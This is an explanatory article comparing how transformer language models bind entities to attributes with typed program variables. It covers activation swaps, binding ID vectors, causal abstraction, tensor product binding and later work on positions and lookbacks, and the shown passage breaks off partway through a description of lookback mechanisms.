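# Variable binding in language models compared with typed program variables

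## What binding is, and what a typed variable would do

Variable binding means linking a name to a value so that the name can later be used to retrieve the value. Computer programs do this explicitly. For example, the line `x = 5` sets aside a place called `x` and puts 5 in it. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, have no built-in instruction like this, yet they routinely answer questions that seem to require one. Since about 2023, researchers have been examining the internals of these networks to learn what they do instead and how closely it resembles a program variable.

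In a language model, binding means keeping each entity in a text joined to its own attribute. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the example of a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. The question is which city Bob lives in. Alice and Bob are the entities, and France and Thailand are their attributes. If the text mentioned only one person and one country, a model could use that country without any binding. With two of each, the model needs some way to keep track of which country goes with which person.

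A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every text. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes afresh for each text. The weights can hold the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, because that is true in every text. But Bob lives in Thailand only in this text, and the next may put him in France, so the link between Bob and Thailand must be in the activations, as Feng and Steinhardt point out. To answer the question, the model has to use the activations to get from Bob to Thailand, and the weights to get from Thailand to Bangkok. A model that answers "Paris" has probably failed at the first step, and one that answers "Chiang Mai" has probably failed at the second.

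### How a transformer moves information

The models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. Feng and Steinhardt chose names and countries that are one token each. Each token position then gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) used 512 numbers per vector in the small model they trained for *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, while large models use several thousand. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Wu and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers and, more ambitiously, as a form of addressable memory.

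Layers contain components called attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

Under that restriction, the vector at "Alice" cannot contain France, because that word comes later in the text. This holds however many layers the network has, so the model cannot go back and write the country at "Alice", as a programmer might first think to do. But the vector at "France" can contain some trace of Alice, and the vectors at the question can draw on the whole text. So a model may store a link to Alice at the "France" token, or it may give both tokens something in common (Feng and Steinhardt propose an abstract tag, the binding ID) and match them when the question arrives. A model may also use both methods.

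### A reference program and five tests

A typed variable is a named place that holds one current value of a declared kind. The program below has two typed variables and gives us a concrete example to compare with binding in language models.

```
type Country = {France, Thailand, Peru}

1   alice : Country = France
2   bob   : Country = Thailand
3   print(bob)
4   bob = Peru
5   print(bob)
```

Running it by hand gives this:

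| After line | `alice` holds | `bob` holds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | nothing yet | |
| 2 | France | Thailand | |
| 3 | France | Thailand | Thailand |
| 4 | France | Peru | |
| 5 | France | Peru | Peru |

(A fixed function from countries to capitals would complete the match with Feng and Steinhardt's question. It would play the part that the weights play in the network.)

Wu and colleagues describe a variable in a classical computer as an address that points to the memory location where the value is stored. The lookup works the same way whatever the value is, so the same five lines would also work for Chile and Norway, given a longer list of countries. These lines are a reference program, meaning a program whose variables researchers compare with a network's internal states, and they yield five tests.

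1. One can replace a value without disturbing the name. Line 4 changes what `bob` holds, and it leaves `alice` alone. `bob` also remains the word to ask under. In a network, it should be possible to exchange whatever represents Thailand for whatever represents Peru, leaving Bob's name or tag in place, so that only the answer about Bob changes.

2. One can follow a name to its value, including through a chain of names. Following a name in this way is called dereferencing. If the program also had the line `carol : Country = bob`, a query about `carol` would have to pass through `bob` to reach a country. Wu and colleagues built their training programs out of such chains. In one of their examples the query is `w`, the program sets `w` to `j`, `j` to `k`, and `k` to 2, and the answer lies three steps away.

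3. The variable accepts only values of its declared type. A line reading `bob = 7` would stop the program with an error. For a network to pass, something in it has to separate countries from other things when a value arrives. It is not enough that people seldom write that Bob lives in 7.

4. A new assignment replaces the old one. After line 4 Thailand has gone from `bob`, and no query will bring it back. This is an awkward test for a transformer, because the sentence about Thailand is still in the text and its activations are still there to read. The network needs some way of preferring the later sentence.

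5. Retrieval is exact, however many variables exist and wherever in the program their assignments stand. The two-thousandth variable is as easy to read as the second, and a variable from the middle of the program is as easy as one from either end.

A system can have some of these five properties without the others. It might replace values cleanly but lose track of them when there are thirty names, or handle a hundred names but accept a 7 where the variable's type doesn't allow it. The properties also require different evidence. Researchers can largely test the fourth and fifth by asking questions and counting correct answers, but testing the first and third requires examining the network's internals.

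### The activation swap

The main tool for examining a model's internals is the activation swap, also called an interchange intervention. Feng and Steinhardt describe it in four steps, given here for the "France" token.

1. Run the model on the original text about Alice and Bob, and save the activations at every position and layer.
2. Run it on a second text of the same form with other people and countries, say Dora in Peru and Emil in Japan, and save those activations too.
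3. Take the first set and replace the activations at "France" with those from "Peru". Leave every other position as it was.
4. Ask the model where Alice lives, and where Bob lives, and see what it answers on the altered activations.

If the model still answers Paris for Alice, the activations at "France" don't affect the answer. At the other extreme, the model might answer as if it had read only the second text, with Dora in Lima and Emil in Tokyo, which would mean that single position contained the whole context. Feng and Steinhardt think both extremes are implausible. A more interesting outcome is that Alice moves to Lima and Bob stays in Bangkok. In that case the position carries the country, and the new country has replaced Alice's old one without changing anything else, which is roughly what the first test requires.

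Positions after "France" normally read from it, so a change there would spread to the tokens for Bob and Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt prevent this by freezing the later positions at their original values. Their swap therefore measures what a position stores that the model can use to answer the question, not how the network built the rest of its representation.

Swaps test whether the network uses a pattern in its activations, which finding the pattern alone does not show. But replacing the whole vector at "France" replaces everything in it, including the country and any tag or trace of order. France and Peru both come first in their texts, so if the model then places Alice in Lima, the swap alone cannot show whether it matched an abstract tag, a position in the list, or something else the texts have in common. Distinguishing these explanations requires texts in which they would lead to different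 answers.

### When a program describes a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of when many such swaps justify saying that a network runs something like the program above. It treats both the program and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. The network's variables are individual neurons, which take real numbers as values, and the program's variables are `alice` and `bob`.

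An alignment connects the two. It assigns each program variable its own group of neurons, along with a translation from the activity of that group to a value of the variable, and it ignores the neurons left over. The program is then an abstraction of the network if matching interventions give matching results. In symbols, with $L$ for the low-level network and $H$ for the high-level program,

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

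for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers. Here $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the program, Solve means "run it and record all the values", and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the program's terms. For Alice, this means that setting `alice` to the value it would have had in another run, and swapping in the aligned activations from that other run, should produce the same answer.

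Geiger and colleagues work through an example small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The program stores whether the first pair matches in one intermediate variable and whether the second pair matches in another, then compares the two. The researchers chose the network's weights by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to the first variable and the other four to the second. When the input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so both systems output False. In a second input, square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, the second pair matches. Copying the program's second variable from the second run into the first changes the output to True, and copying the values of the four corresponding neurons does the same in the network.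 Three shapes in four positions make 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to pair an original input with one to copy from. The network and the program give the same output in every case.

Ordinary accuracy could not have shown this, because a lookup table with 81 entries would give the same outputs as the program without containing either intermediate variable. Only the swaps distinguish the two. Geiger and colleagues measure agreement between the program and the network by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which both give the same output. If the original and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the measure equals ordinary accuracy.

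Matching a program's variables to parts of a network is harder when the network has learned from data. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task instead of choosing its weights, they could not tell from the weights whether it followed the program. They had to search for a rotation of the activations, a new set of axes, to find the program's variables. The relevant units may therefore be directions that run across many neurons. An alignment between a variable and a group of neurons is wrong if two inputs produce the same activity in those neurons but the program gives the variable different values, because no translation from activity to values could produce both.

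The agreement is also usually partial, so it matters how one summarises it. Geiger and colleagues leave open which interventions to sample, how to score a mismatch, and whether to report an average or some other measure. Agreement can average 95 per cent on short lists and fail completely on long ones, so a single figure may not be enough to settle the fifth test.

In this framework, every variable has a non-empty set of permitted values, so any variable in a reference program is, by definition, typed in a weak sense. The set for `alice` is France, Thailand and Peru, so no intervention can set `alice` to 7. The translation from neurons to values is also undefined for patterns of activity that no input produces. Matching a typed program under swaps therefore shows that a network's states behave like countries when the experimenter supplies countries. It does not show that the network would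 reject other values, so the third test needs separate evidence.

### The older dispute over symbols in networks

Researchers were debating whether networks can bind variables long before the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. They defended Classical models, which they defined by two claims. The first is that complex representations have simpler ones as literal parts, so the symbol for Mary is a piece of the symbol for "John loves Mary". The second is that mental processes operate on the form of a representation, so a rule that derives P from "P and Q" applies whatever P and Q are. They added that the physical counterparts of this structure must cause the system's behaviour. A system that contained symbolic expressions but ran without regard to their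 structure would not count as Classical. Swapping activations is a fairly direct way to check a condition of this kind.

A side example in the paper illustrates a binding failure. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally by switching on a set of features: John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary switches on the same set, so the network can't distinguish the two. Similarly, a network that records only that Alice, France, Bob and Thailand occurred can't distinguish which person goes with which country. One could add a feature for each combination, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", but the number of features would then grow to something like the number of sentences in the language.

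Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one can build a Turing machine out of a network and run any symbolic language on it. In their view, such a network would only be the hardware for a Classical mind. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) reduces this to a dilemma in which connectionist models either associate unstructured representations and cannot account for much of cognition, or process structured ones and merely describe implementation.

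Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made numerous attempts at structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The most explicit of these attempts began as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a method for storing bindings in a plain vector of activity, without a separate register for each variable. He also rejected the second option in the dilemma, that networks merely implement symbolic systems, because he thought such networks would be faster and more tolerant of faults but just as brittle.

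The recipe is short. Represent each variable by one vector and each value by another. To bind them, multiply every number in the value by every number in the variable, which gives a grid called the tensor product. To store several bindings, add the grids. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob (0.6, 0.8), and let France be (1, 0) and Thailand (0, 1). With a row for each number of the country and a column for each number of the person, the text about Alice and Bob becomes

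$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the two countries gives a sum with (0.6, 0.8) in its top row and (1, 0) in its bottom row. The two situations now have different sums, although they had the same set of features.

To find Bob's country, one multiplies each row by a vector for Bob, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Using Bob's own vector gives (0.6, 1), which is Thailand plus 0.6 times France. The 0.6 is the overlap between Bob's and Alice's vectors, and Smolensky proves that interference always comes from such overlap. The vector (0, 1.25) gives 1 with Bob's vector and 0 with Alice's, so using it instead returns (0, 1), which is exactly Thailand. Such a vector exists for every variable as long as the variables' vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is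 a weighted sum of the others.

Subtracting France-times-Alice and adding Peru-times-Alice moves Alice from France to Peru without affecting Bob, so the scheme easily passes the first of the five tests. Smolensky also shows that a value can itself serve as a variable, which the second test requires for chains. Rebinding is harder because exact retrieval assumes one value per variable. If a network only adds the new pair, as it might on reading a later sentence, a query about Alice returns both France and Peru, so some mechanism must remove the old pair.

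The number of bindings sets a firmer limit. Vectors of two numbers can represent only two people independently, and adding a third prevents exact retrieval. Beyond that point, retrieval gets gradually worse as bindings are added. For variables with random vectors of $N$ numbers, Smolensky calculates that the expected interference grows as large as the correct signal at about $\sqrt{\pi(N-1)/2} + 1$ bindings. This is about 13 for $N = 101$ and 26 for $N = 401$, so quadrupling the vector length roughly doubles the number of bindings. He calls the estimate very conservative because errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but a program's memory does not degrade this way as variables are added. On the third test, the multiplication works on any vector of the right length, so 7 could be bound to Bob as easily as Thailand could.

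## Activation swaps in short lists: binding ID vectors

Smolensky's scheme needs multiplication because it puts every pair into one vector, and addition alone would not preserve which items were paired. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it could add a tag to each. This is the main idea of the binding ID hypothesis, which Feng and Steinhardt set out in four steps.

1. For each pair in the text, the model makes an abstract tag, the binding ID, which does not depend on the particular name or country. The first pair gets tag 0, the next gets tag 1, and so on.
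2. At the entity's token, the model stores the entity together with its tag.
3. At the attribute's token, the model stores the attribute together with the same tag.
4. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches the entity's.

Feng and Steinhardt write $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ for what the model stores when entity $e$ has tag $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for what it stores when attribute $a$ has tag $k$. The most specific version of the hypothesis is that storing means adding:

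$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f_E(e)$ is a vector for the entity and $f_A(a)$ a vector for the attribute. Tag $k$ is a pair of vectors, $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, which can differ as long as the model can match one to the other.

Most of the experiments run LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on the texts about people and capital cities, which Feng and Steinhardt call the CAPITALS task.

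### Swapping and moving whole states

The simplest experiment is the activation swap already described for "France" and "Peru". The hypothesis predicts that each token holds everything the model needs to know about its own entity or attribute, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. In texts with two people, the prediction held. Replacing the state at the first country changed the answer about the first person to the new country's capital and left the other person where he was. Replacing the state at the name made the old country belong to the new person. When they replaced both, the new person lived in the new country, and a question about the original person, whose name was no longer in the activations, produced a roughly even spread over the possible answers. (Part of the information about an entity turned out to sit at the token just after the name, so in all their experiments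 they treated the two tokens as one.)

The model used the country copied from a text about Dora to answer a question about Alice, so whatever links a person to a country can't depend on Dora's name. This counts against the idea that the model stores something like "Alice's country" at the word "France", which it could have done because "France" comes after "Alice". The state copied from Dora's text would then contain "Dora's country", and the model should not have been able to use it for Alice.

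Binding could still depend on the tokens' positions. LLaMA and Pythia, another family of language models that Feng and Steinhardt tested, use rotary position embeddings, in which each layer applies position information when it compares two tokens. Since the residual stream does not store that information, an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the two names until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. If the model had found Bob's country by looking at the second country's position, the swap should have reversed its answers. Moving the names made almost no difference.

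Moving the countries had a small effect. Whichever country came later in the text became a more probable answer to questions about both people. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a bias separate from binding, because it favours the later attribute no matter who owns it. They suggest that it arises because rotary embeddings reduce attention to distant tokens, and the question comes at the end. They correct for it by taking the log probability of each answer, subtracting the median for that attribute over all the questions, and checking which of the attributes in the text scores highest. This seems a fair way to find out where the binding information is, since the correction uses no knowledge of the right answers. But the model still has the bias in ordinary use, whereas in the reference program the order of the assignments on lines 1 and 2 does not affect reading `bob`.

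### Exchanging the tags alone

Swapping a whole state moves the country and its tag together. To test the tags on their own, Feng and Steinhardt needed a way to change them without touching the countries. They could not observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ directly, because the activations contain only sums, but they could estimate the difference

$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0).$$

Using 500 samples, they subtracted the average activation at the first country from the average at the second. Both positions draw on the same list of countries, so the countries' own contributions cancel, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags.

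Here is the arithmetic with invented vectors of three numbers, far shorter than the real ones.

| | Content | Tag | Stored sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, tag 0 | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 1) |
| Thailand, tag 1 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 3, 3) |

The difference between the tags is (1, 0, 3) − (0, 1, 1) = (1, −1, 2). Adding it to the sum for France gives (5, 1, 3), which is what the model would have stored for France with tag 1. Subtracting it from the sum for Thailand gives (1, 4, 1), which is Thailand with tag 0. Alice still has tag 0, so a question about her now leads to Thailand, and the model should answer "Bangkok". Swapping the tags on the names as well gives Alice tag 1, the same as France, and the answer goes back to "Paris".

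The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, measured against the original text, after each change.

| Question about | No change | Attribute tags exchanged | Entity tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The score compares only the two answers that the text supports, so a model that had lost its tags would be right about half the time. A score near zero means that the model was reliably giving each person the other's city. When Feng and Steinhardt added random vectors of the same length instead, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the added vectors, not just their size.

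Two-person lists therefore do well on the first test. Swapping the state at the attribute replaces a value and leaves the name in place, as line 4 of the reference program does. Exchanging tags leaves both values where they are and changes which name leads to which, like exchanging the addresses stored under two names. Replacing a value works less well when the value is long. In BIOS, another of the paper's tasks, each attribute is a biography of about a sentence, and replacing the state at its first token did not replace the attribute, because the information was spread over many tokens. In a program, the programmer can replace a variable's text in one step, however long it is.

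### The space of tags

Tags that are close together are more likely to be confused than tags that are far apart, whereas address 1000 in a computer's memory is no more likely to be mistaken for 1001 than for 5000. Using LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt took the differences between the tags in three-person texts to get two vectors, whose combinations form a plane. In a two-person text, they first gave both pairs the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a point from the plane to each pair, keeping one point fixed and moving the other across a grid.

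The model was right about half the time when the two points were close together, but its accuracy was consistently high when they were far enough apart, even at points between the original three tags or well outside the triangle they form. So the model can use tags it never assigned itself, provided it can distinguish them. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare tags, since attention scores come from products of two vectors and could supply a measure of distance. The confusion between nearby tags is the problem with overlapping vectors that Smolensky described. It suggests that tags could become too crowded to distinguish as the number of people grows, although two pairs are too few to show this.

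The same tags also work across different kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in three-person CAPITALS texts with differences estimated on another task.

| Source of the tags | Form of the text | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
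| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| BIOS | A name, then a short biography | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |
| No tags | | 0.30 |

Chance is 0.33. PARALLEL is the most informative result because all the names come before all the countries, so a tag that only marked words from the same sentence would not have worked. In SHAPES the colour is the entity and the shape is the attribute, so the attribute comes first, but the tags still carry over fairly well. BIOS is only moderately above chance, which fits with its long attributes. Since the tags work equally for countries, fruit and shapes, they presumably do not record the type of value they mark.

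Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and their edits worked better in larger models. They take this as a sign that larger models can have tidier internal structure, though all of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Following a tag to an answer

The second test is whether one can follow a name to its value, and through a chain of lookups. The tag exchange already shows a single lookup, in which the model goes from Alice to her tag and from the tag to a country. Feng and Steinhardt also checked whether further reasoning uses the altered binding. In their ONEHOP task, the text places Elizabeth in France and Ryan in Scotland. The question adds that the person living in Vienna likes rose, the one in Edinburgh rust, the one in Tokyo orange and the one in Paris tan, and the model must name the colour Elizabeth likes.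 To reach "tan", it must go from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan.

This task was hard enough that they used the larger LLaMA-65B, which was right 73 per cent of the time about the first person and 79 per cent about the second. Exchanging the attribute tags lowered these scores to 25 and 28 per cent, and exchanging both kinds of tag restored them to 71 and 77. Reversing every answer, right or wrong, would have given 27 and 21 per cent, so exchanging the attribute tags came close to a complete reversal. The later steps evidently start from whatever country the tags lead to.

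That is good evidence for dereferencing one link but weaker evidence for chains, because Feng and Steinhardt edited only the link between person and country. How the model gets from Paris to tan is still unknown. ONEHOP also contains nothing like `carol : Country = bob`, where one name stands for another.

Tags also allow lookup in both directions, whereas a typed variable in the reference program leads only from name to value. To find which variable holds Thailand, the program would have to search all of them. In a further set of experiments, each sentence joined three things, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." One of the three was the same in both sentences, and the question gave one of the other two and asked for the remaining one. Exchanging tags reversed the answers almost perfectly in all six arrangements, including both name to hobby and hobby to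 name.

### A task without tags

Feng and Steinhardt found one task where the model does not use binding IDs. The prompt lists answer options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives a film review, and the model must reply with the letter of the correct option. LLaMA-30B could not do this when the options came before the review, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, which had additional training in following instructions.

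The researchers ran a second text with the letters exchanged, so that A stood for Negative and C for Positive, and copied the activations from the ends of its lines into the first text. Copying the activations at the last token of the option word and the white space after it was enough to change nearly all the answers. These tokens were identical in the two texts, and the options came in the same order. Copying the activations would therefore have changed nothing if they had held only the option and its tag, so they must also have held the letter.

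Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, in which one member of the pair is stored at the other's token. The swaps in CAPITALS had been evidence against this arrangement. Here the first test fails, at least at that token, because swapping in a new option also brings in its letter. Both the task and the model differ from those in the main experiments, so it is hard to say which explains the result. Either way, a model that binds by tags in one text may not do so in another.

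### Tags and order of mention

In all the two-person texts, tag 0 belongs to whoever comes first, which leaves open what the tag represents. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that models mark entities and attributes by their order in the text. They used lists of seven objects in seven boxes (coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on) and recorded the activation at the box's letter in the question that followed. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

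In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters. Dai and colleagues then took a question about the first box and moved the activation along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone instead of the coffee. After two steps, it answered the map. But a third step still gave the map, and a fourth skipped the coat and gave the string. Their explanation is that each place in the order takes up a stretch of the direction, so equal steps may land in the same stretch twice or skip one. Across many texts, the answer that gained most from a given number of steps was usually the attribute that many places down the list. They found similar patterns in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia families.

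Order of mention is different from token position, so this is consistent with the finding that position hardly matters. Alice is the first person in the text whether her name is the second token or the fortieth. Dai and colleagues separated the two by putting filler words such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which shifted every token in it but kept the order. The value along their direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler. They also used repeated sentences as padding, so that boxes at different places in the order had the same token position, and their values along the direction still followed the order.

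Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations only after the model had computed them. By then the activations at "Thailand" would already have carried the second pair's tag, and moving them did not remove it. The two findings are consistent if order of mention determines which tag a pair receives, and the tag, not the token position, determines which attribute the model retrieves. Similarly, a compiler may place variables in memory in the order they are declared, while the running program finds them by address.

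Dai and colleagues examined only the tokens of the question, so their work does not show how the tokens of the list come to carry their order. When they rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), the direction still tracked the order of both almost as well, so it marks order whether or not anything is bound. A model can use matching order numbers to join a pair, but the numbers alone do not record that the pair belongs together.

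This also weakens the claim that the tag is abstract. Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that factorizability and position independence together imply the binding ID mechanism. But their definition allows the tag for the $k$-th pair to be the number $k$. In that case, the model is using a positional mechanism based on the pair's index rather than the token's position. An abstract tag and a pair index predict the same answers for two people in a fixed format, so only longer lists, where the index becomes a less reliable guide, can distinguish them.

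### The search for components

Tags explain what the model matches, but not which parts of the network do the matching and fetch the value. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) had made an early attempt to find the parts that fetch the value. They gave LLaMA-13B short arithmetic problems that set `x` and `y` and then ask for, say, their sum. They looked for the components that copy the value of `x` to the last token, where the model produces its answer. The 1,640 candidates were the attention heads and the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately.

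They trained a mask to select which components' outputs to replace with their outputs on a second text. The training aimed for the answer to change to the second text's answer when that text had a different `x`, but to stay the same when it had a different operation, minus instead of plus. The trained mask selected nine heads and one MLP. On held-out problems, swapping the outputs of these ten components gave the intended result 84 per cent of the time for a changed `x` and 82 per cent for a changed operation. With multiplication, which was not included in training, the figures were 84 and 91 per cent.

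The condition about the operation was essential. Without it, training chose ten MLPs, mostly in later layers, that met the first condition 93 per cent of the time but the operation condition only 11 per cent. These MLPs probably carried the finished answer, so swapping them changed the sum along with `x`. The ten components from the full search seem to handle the value before the model calculates with it, much as a program reads `x` the same way whether it is about to add or multiply. Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer and tested on 90 examples, so this is more a proof of concept than a map of the circuit.

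A search of this sort always returns some top-ranked components, even if the model has no good way of doing the task, so those components may have little to do with binding. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for relevant heads in three small models, using texts that place two people in two cities. Pythia 1B named the right city first only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for OLMo 1B and 91 per cent for OLMoE. The five highest-ranked heads in Pythia gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, and mainly attended to the first token of the text.

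### The objection from flexible maps

Davies and colleagues trained their mask to produce the outcomes they were looking for, which raises a more general worry about comparing networks with programs. As Geiger and colleagues define it, an alignment between a program and a network includes a map that rearranges the network's activations before the swap. If researchers may choose that map freely, they may be able to find the program in any network.

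Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is so. If the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm matches every network under swaps of the usual kind, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At each layer, some state leads to each possible output.
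- The order of the program's steps fits the order of the layers.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The idea behind the proof is that if every input produces a distinct state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the state, compute what the program would do with it, and output a state that leads to the corresponding answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

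Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a non-linear map, Pythia models agreed perfectly with a simple algorithm for this task, even when their weights were random. The models with random weights could not do the task, so agreement here did not require the last assumption. Linear maps approached perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and during training their agreement roughly tracked the model's performance on the task. When they trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, although the theorem puts no limit on what a map could do.

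One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this restriction some support by noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues answer that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear map might miss it. Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features* (2026), some linear maps joined causally unrelated features into an apparent variable, such as one in which a subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

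The objection affects the experiments on short lists to different degrees. It does not apply to swapping whole states or moving activations to new positions, because neither involves a map. When Feng and Steinhardt copied the entire vector at "Peru", they had nothing to adjust until the answer came out right. Their tag exchange depends on an estimated vector, but they obtained it by subtracting averages, without using the model's answers, and then added it. Dai and colleagues also found their direction without using the answers, but they chose the layer that affected the answers most and had to set the size of the steps. The mask of Davies and colleagues is the most vulnerable to the objection, since they fitted it to the answers. Even so, it can only include or leave out whole components, and its success on multiplication would be surprising if it had merely fitted the training problems.

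Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, raise a different problem, which also applies to whole-state swaps. A swap that changes the answer shows that changing those activations is sufficient to change it, but not that they are necessary or that no other route leads to the same answer. Similarly, a vector that shifts the model's behaviour can be used to control it, but further evidence is needed to show that the model itself computes with that vector. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether the effect carries over to other kinds of text and whether several interventions combine as they should. The tag vectors do well on both, since tags from PARALLEL work on CAPITALS and the two exchanges cancel. These results do not show that the tag is the only route to the answer. A model might keep both a tag and some trace of the name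 at the country's token, and rely on the tag only because it is enough in a list of two.

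## Activation swaps in longer lists: position, name and pointer

Tags, list positions and names can conflict in more ways in longer lists than in lists of two or three people. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) used lists of seven boxes, as Dai and colleagues did, to find out which parts of a network handle position.

Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model can't find a matching string of words and copy what follows. Llama-7B gave the right object 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among the seven.

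To find the attention heads involved, the researchers replaced what one head passes to another with what it passes when the model reads a scrambled text, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They worked backwards from the output and found 72 heads that operate in four stages.

1. Five heads at the box's label in the list gather information about its clause.
2. Twenty heads at the same label in the question pick this up and detect the position of the right object.
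3. Seven heads carry the position to the last token.
4. Forty heads at the last token use the position to attend to the right object, and copy it.

When the output of every other head was fixed at its average, these 72 heads still scored 66 per cent. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost nothing.

The claim that the middle stages carry a position rests on swapping head outputs between texts. Suppose the original text has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, with a question about Box X. A second text has a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, with a question about Box C. If a head carries the object, copying its output from the second text into the first should make the model answer "computer". If it carries a position, the answer should be "cross", the third object in the original list. Most of the heads in the second and third stages carried the position,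 and all forty in the last stage carried the object. The researchers could not establish what the first five heads do.

They were also unsure what "position" meant. In further swaps, they changed the form of the second text and counted how often the model still gave the object at the predicted place. It did so 35 per cent of the time with random words before the list, 25 per cent with an extra clause about a box at the start, and 18 per cent when "is in" became "is not in" for the box in question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model counts the pairs of boxes and objects from the start of the text and also tracks how each pair is related. But the highest score in the series was only 38 per cent, so position did not explain most of the answers.

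Llama-7B kept the same method after further training. Two versions trained on arithmetic scored 82 per cent on the box task, and the same 72 heads still produced most of that performance. Copying the output of the last-stage heads from a trained version into the original model was enough to raise the original's score to the same level.

### Addresses, pointers and payloads

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the full process from question to answer in a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question asks what Carla believes the cup contains. A character who did not see a drink poured should have no belief about it, so the right answer in that case is "unknown". The researchers describe a pattern they call a lookback.

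1. An early token, such as "Carla", holds a piece of reference information, in this case that she is the second character.
2. The model copies this to a later token in the story, where it acts as an address. The same token holds a payload, which is whatever the model may need to retrieve.
3. The model copies the same information to a token in the question, where it acts as a pointer.
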